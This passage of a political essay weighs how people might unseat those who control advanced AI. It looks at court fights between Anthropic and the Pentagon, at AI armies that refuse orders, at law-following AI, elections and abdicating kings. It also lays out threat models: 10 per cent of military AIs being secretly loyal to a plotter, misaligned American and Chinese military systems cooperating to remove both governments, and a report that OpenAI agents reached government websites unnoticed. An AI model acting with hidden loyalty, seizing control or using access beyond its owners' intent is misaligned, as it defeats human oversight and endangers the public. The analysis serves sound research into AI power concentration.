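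Cotra would require companies to sell any model that they use internally, so that none could keep its best systems to itself. Keeping several companies level with each other would also help, but a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe. One of Cotra's readers thinks the government is much more likely to nationalise the companies, partly or completely. That would stop a company from taking over, but it would also give a head of government control of the AI systems, and most of the risk that nonplus describes already involves a head of government.

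A government also has to want to restrain the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the executives of the largest AI companies signed a commitment they called "morally binding". Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the companies' own boards handle the audits, and that no public authority receives reports or can punish a breach.

The American government has been much less accommodating towards Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. The following month Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in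 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority on the appeals court accepted the government's view that the danger was Anthropic's ability to influence how its own models behave. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

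The case shows companies and governments checking each other, though not equally. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the government's terms and could sue. The government could penalise the company and buy from its competitors. Competition helped the government, because no single supplier's refusal could leave it without AI. If one company had been 64 times ahead, the government would have found it much harder to do without that company. The government's argument is also worrying for anyone who hopes that suppliers will restrain the state, because a company can enforce limits on its models only if it keeps some influence over them, and the court accepted that this influence was a security risk.

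Ordinary people did not decide this contest between a company, a government department and judges, though they would have benefited if Anthropic had won its limits on surveillance. A split among the powerful helps the people below most when one side needs them, as in Catalonia and Saint-Domingue, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic needed them here.

Foreign powers might also unseat those who control advanced AI. AFP's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two dominant powers in AI. In July, IANS's *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026) put the Chinese company DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American leaders. Rivals this close could threaten each other's rulers, at least until one gained a large lead.

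Victory by a foreign power would not necessarily free anyone. Thebes freed the Messenian helots to deprive Sparta of their harvests. Freeing the people of a fully automated country would give the victor no similar advantage, because that country's strength would come from data centres and factories. The victor could take those over and leave the population unfree.

Weaker countries may prefer common rules. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could warn the world that somebody was about to gain control, but it would need help from states with comparable AI to remove a controller who ignored it.

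### Machines that refuse orders

Soldiers have sometimes saved a population by refusing to shoot, and developers could try to build AI that would do the same. Anthropic attempts this in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. The version published in January 2026 says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed "many hands", including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request.

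In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well, but that it might be legal to build military robots that just follow the president's instructions.

An army made up of copies of one AI model could also help the population by refusing an order all at once. Petrograd's mutineers had to persuade one regiment after another, and an earlier mutiny had failed because nobody joined it. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they would tend to respond to the same order in the same way. But for the same reason, one successful attempt at retraining could make the entire army obey.

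To guard against that, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, suggests building models with different allegiances that check each other, much as James Madison hoped ambition would counteract ambition in the American government. It also proposes requiring several parties to authorise any important action and enabling outsiders to verify what a system has been built to do.

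Refusal might not be enough, however. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may withdraw its help but should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining, even if Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct. This caution is sensible because developers cannot yet be sure of a model's judgment, and a model that would fight its owners for a good cause might also fight them for a bad one. But the Volynsky soldiers did more than agree not to fire again. They then went to the other barracks to spread the mutiny, and a model that only stops working would not take that second step.

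Passive machines can even make a coup easier. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most join whichever side they think will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody objects, everyone concludes that they have. A tenth of the army can succeed this way although the rest would prefer the old government.

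The same could happen with AI. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says it would be enough for 10 per cent of the military systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So refusal protects people well against a ruler who needs all the machines, but poorly against a plotter who needs only a few obedient ones and has them. It therefore matters which models the constitution covers. It applies to Anthropic's main, generally available models, but the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and other developers can write different rules.

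A machine also has to recognise an illegitimate order. The soldiers in Znamenskaya Square could see the people they were shooting, but a model may be given a list of phone numbers to sort with no sign that the police will use the results to arrest protest organisers. A careful plotter could divide the work into thousands of harmless-looking tasks.

Obeying the law is a clearer standard than refusing to do wrong, which is one reason Cotra wants companies to train their models to follow the law instead of the company, with an outside body to check. But laws can be unjust. In England after the Black Death, law-abiding machines would have arrested every labourer who left for better pay, much more efficiently than village constables did. Modern rulers can also change the law. Davidson describes how Venezuela's leaders turned a democracy into an autocracy partly by filling the courts and the legislature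 with supporters and changing laws. Machines that obeyed the law would have enforced many of those changes.

Law-following AI would therefore do most for people who already had good laws when it arrived. They would benefit when it refused a ruler's orders, but the machines, or the engineers who trained them, would be the ones resisting him. People could play a larger part if the machines needed their consent. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes dividing a cryptographic key among all citizens for this purpose. If the controllers could not bypass the key, refusing to use it would work like a strike, even in a country where nobody had a job. But somebody would have to persuade or force the controllers to build such a system before they were secure enough to refuse.

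### Machines that take over

AI might disobey the people who control it to pursue its own goals. Cotra expects every major army to depend on AI eventually, because each will need it to defend against the others. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training may accidentally reward them for undermining human control. In one scenario Cotra considers, the American and Chinese military systems are both badly misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. They might then cooperate to remove both governments, even if their goals differed.

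Some evidence already suggests that companies do not fully control their systems. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Görgen writes that the company did not notice at the time. The controllers' security depends on advanced AI doing only what its owners want, and this incident counts against that assumption, although accessing a website falls far short of overthrowing a government.

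If the machines did take over, the strong claim would no longer apply, because there would be no human controllers left to overthrow. The population would not necessarily gain anything. Egypt's peasants still paid rent and taxes after the Mamluks murdered their sultan. Machines that could support themselves would not need people even for rent, which the Mamluks depended on.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* that rule by kind machines would still be a dictatorship. He accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but does not think anyone, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. In his view, a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process. People under a kind machine might live very well, but they would have no way to remove it if it changed or if they came to disagree with it.

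### Open models and succession

Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Opponents of a regime could use these models for analysis, translation and programming, and the regime could not easily switch the models off. The population would then be acting for itself, with tools it already had.

But running AI at scale takes expensive chips, and a few companies control most of them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. A dissident with a home computer would be able to run one copy of a good model, while a government might run millions. Open models would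 be more dangerous to a regime if the people who ran its data centres sided with the dissident.

Death could also unseat those who control advanced AI, unless AI finds a way to prevent it. When Stalin died in March 1953, his colleagues competed to replace him. Within weeks Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police, arranged an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In June the other leaders had army officers help arrest Beria, and they later had him shot. Many prisoners gained their freedom without overthrowing anyone, because Stalin was dead and his heirs wanted a change.

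An AI army might make succession more orderly or more dangerous. If the machines obeyed an office, they would accept the next person to hold it. If they obeyed one individual, that person's death could leave several heirs with competing claims, and perhaps an army that obeyed none of them. A claimant might then offer the public concessions in return for support, but might have no use for that support if the machines alone could decide the contest.

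### Law and votes

Predictions that people will become powerless often assume that political power follows economic power. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law and democracy do not simply follow capital. Much evidence supports him. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. He spent ten years in prison, and a state company acquired most of his oil business. Democracies tax the rich heavily to support people who do not work. Highland crofters, whose landlords could have managed without them, used their votes to win secure tenure.

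The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* explains that people can turn one kind into another, but less easily than one might expect. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become very rich or famous. This difficulty supports Krier's objection, but the post also concludes that political power is largely a product of the other three, because money, force and persuasion can all help someone get it. Krier's objection is strongest if AI concentrates only wealth. If the same few people also controlled the weapons and what everyone else read and watched, the law would have fewer independent defenders.

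Khodorkovsky's case points to the same weakness. The state could beat the richest man in Russia because police officers obeyed it. Courts and parliaments have no army of their own, so they depend on people with guns to carry out their decisions, and under full automation they would depend on machines instead.

Suppose a president who commands an automated army loses an election. If the machines obey the law, they stop taking the president's orders when the new president takes office. The voters have then unseated a controller of advanced AI without striking or fighting. If the machines are loyal to the president personally, the election result changes nothing unless the president chooses to leave.

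Elections therefore let people act for themselves even when nobody needs their work. A defender of the strong claim could answer that the president in the first case never really controlled the machines, since they were always going to obey a successor. But that would limit the claim to rulers whose machines obey them no matter what, which would make it true almost by definition.

Voters could also remove a president but leave the people with real power in place. Hadshar imagines such a country in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Political parties use AI systems to help choose their candidates, and the technology companies that run the systems bias them towards candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by offering larger handouts. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe. The public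 can still vote out the government, but does not know enough to change anything else, and AI has replaced the officials who might have objected.

### Why kings gave up power

Those who control advanced AI might also give up power voluntarily. Online discussions of gradual disempowerment have cited European kings as an example, because several royal families kept their thrones while losing nearly all their power. One participant objected that the loss was neither gradual nor gentle. The English executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, the American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what could happen to kings who refused.

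If fear explains these concessions, they offer little hope to people whom those who control advanced AI have no reason to fear. But the same participant thought that some aristocrats had also been sincerely persuaded. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and they often argued for giving the people more power. Aristocrats read them anyway. Louis XVI's court, for example, tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because he was much wittier than anyone who flattered the aristocracy.

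AI might end that advantage, since a controller could have an AI flatterer as witty as Voltaire. But the participant suspected that a small share of the world's computing power would be enough to make arguments about as engaging as anyone else's. If so, and if the controllers were willing to listen, critics could still get a hearing and the better argument might win.

Another participant questioned how much power medieval kings had to lose, since they depended on their nobles. The nobles tolerated a king largely because they needed someone to settle their disputes, and they might remove him if he displeased enough of them. On this view, kings were never as secure as the controllers of advanced AI could be, so their history shows little about what a truly secure ruler would do.

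Bhutan may be the best evidence that conviction can be enough to make a ruler give up power. Its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, ordered work to begin on a democratic constitution in 2001, although there was little public demand for one and many of his subjects said they would rather he went on ruling. He abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, and the country held its first parliamentary elections in 2008. He had not always been so generous, since around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled the country or were driven out during his reign in the early 1990s. Fear may also have played some part in his decision, since the king of nearby Nepal was fighting a Maoist revolt while the constitution was being written, and Nepal abolished its monarchy two months after Bhutan voted.
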